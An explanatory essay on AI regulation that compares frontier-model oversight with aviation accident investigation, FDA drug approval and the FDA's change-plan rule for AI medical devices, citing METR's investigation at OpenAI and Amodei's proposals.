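Aviation's greatest advantage over surgery may be how it investigates accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, is independent of the FAA and can compel companies to hand over evidence. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand full transcripts, and METR praised its openness. But METR also admitted that its reliance on good relations with AI companies, and its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, affected some of its judgment calls. A crash investigator with legal powers would have less reason to worry about staying on good terms with companies. According to The Decoder,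 METR thinks a thorough investigation would require the ability to rerun the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

Drug regulation's main strengths are the safeguards that AI releases most lack. A manufacturer normally has to show in controlled trials that a drug works before selling it, and the FDA can refuse approval. None of the main AI releases of 2026 had a comparable trial. However, Amodei says drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and a company that released a model every eight weeks would produce at least 45 more in that time. Drug trials also mostly measure what happens to the people who take the drug, so they would need as much adapting as the surgical template to cover people who don't use the model. Amodei wants regulators to approve drugs faster, partly by accepting AI simulations in place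 of some experiments. For AI, Amodei seems to want the FDA's power to refuse approval, but not its timetable.

Any of these templates would require Congress to go much further than it was planning to. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios described the proposals as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

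None of the three handles constant change as well as surgery's pathway does, but the FDA has a promising rule for medical devices that contain AI. The maker can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A similar rule for frontier models would let a developer adjust a classifier or correct a known fault immediately. It would not cover new training that might give the model abilities nobody had predicted, and a model retrained in that way would have to return to an earlier stage.
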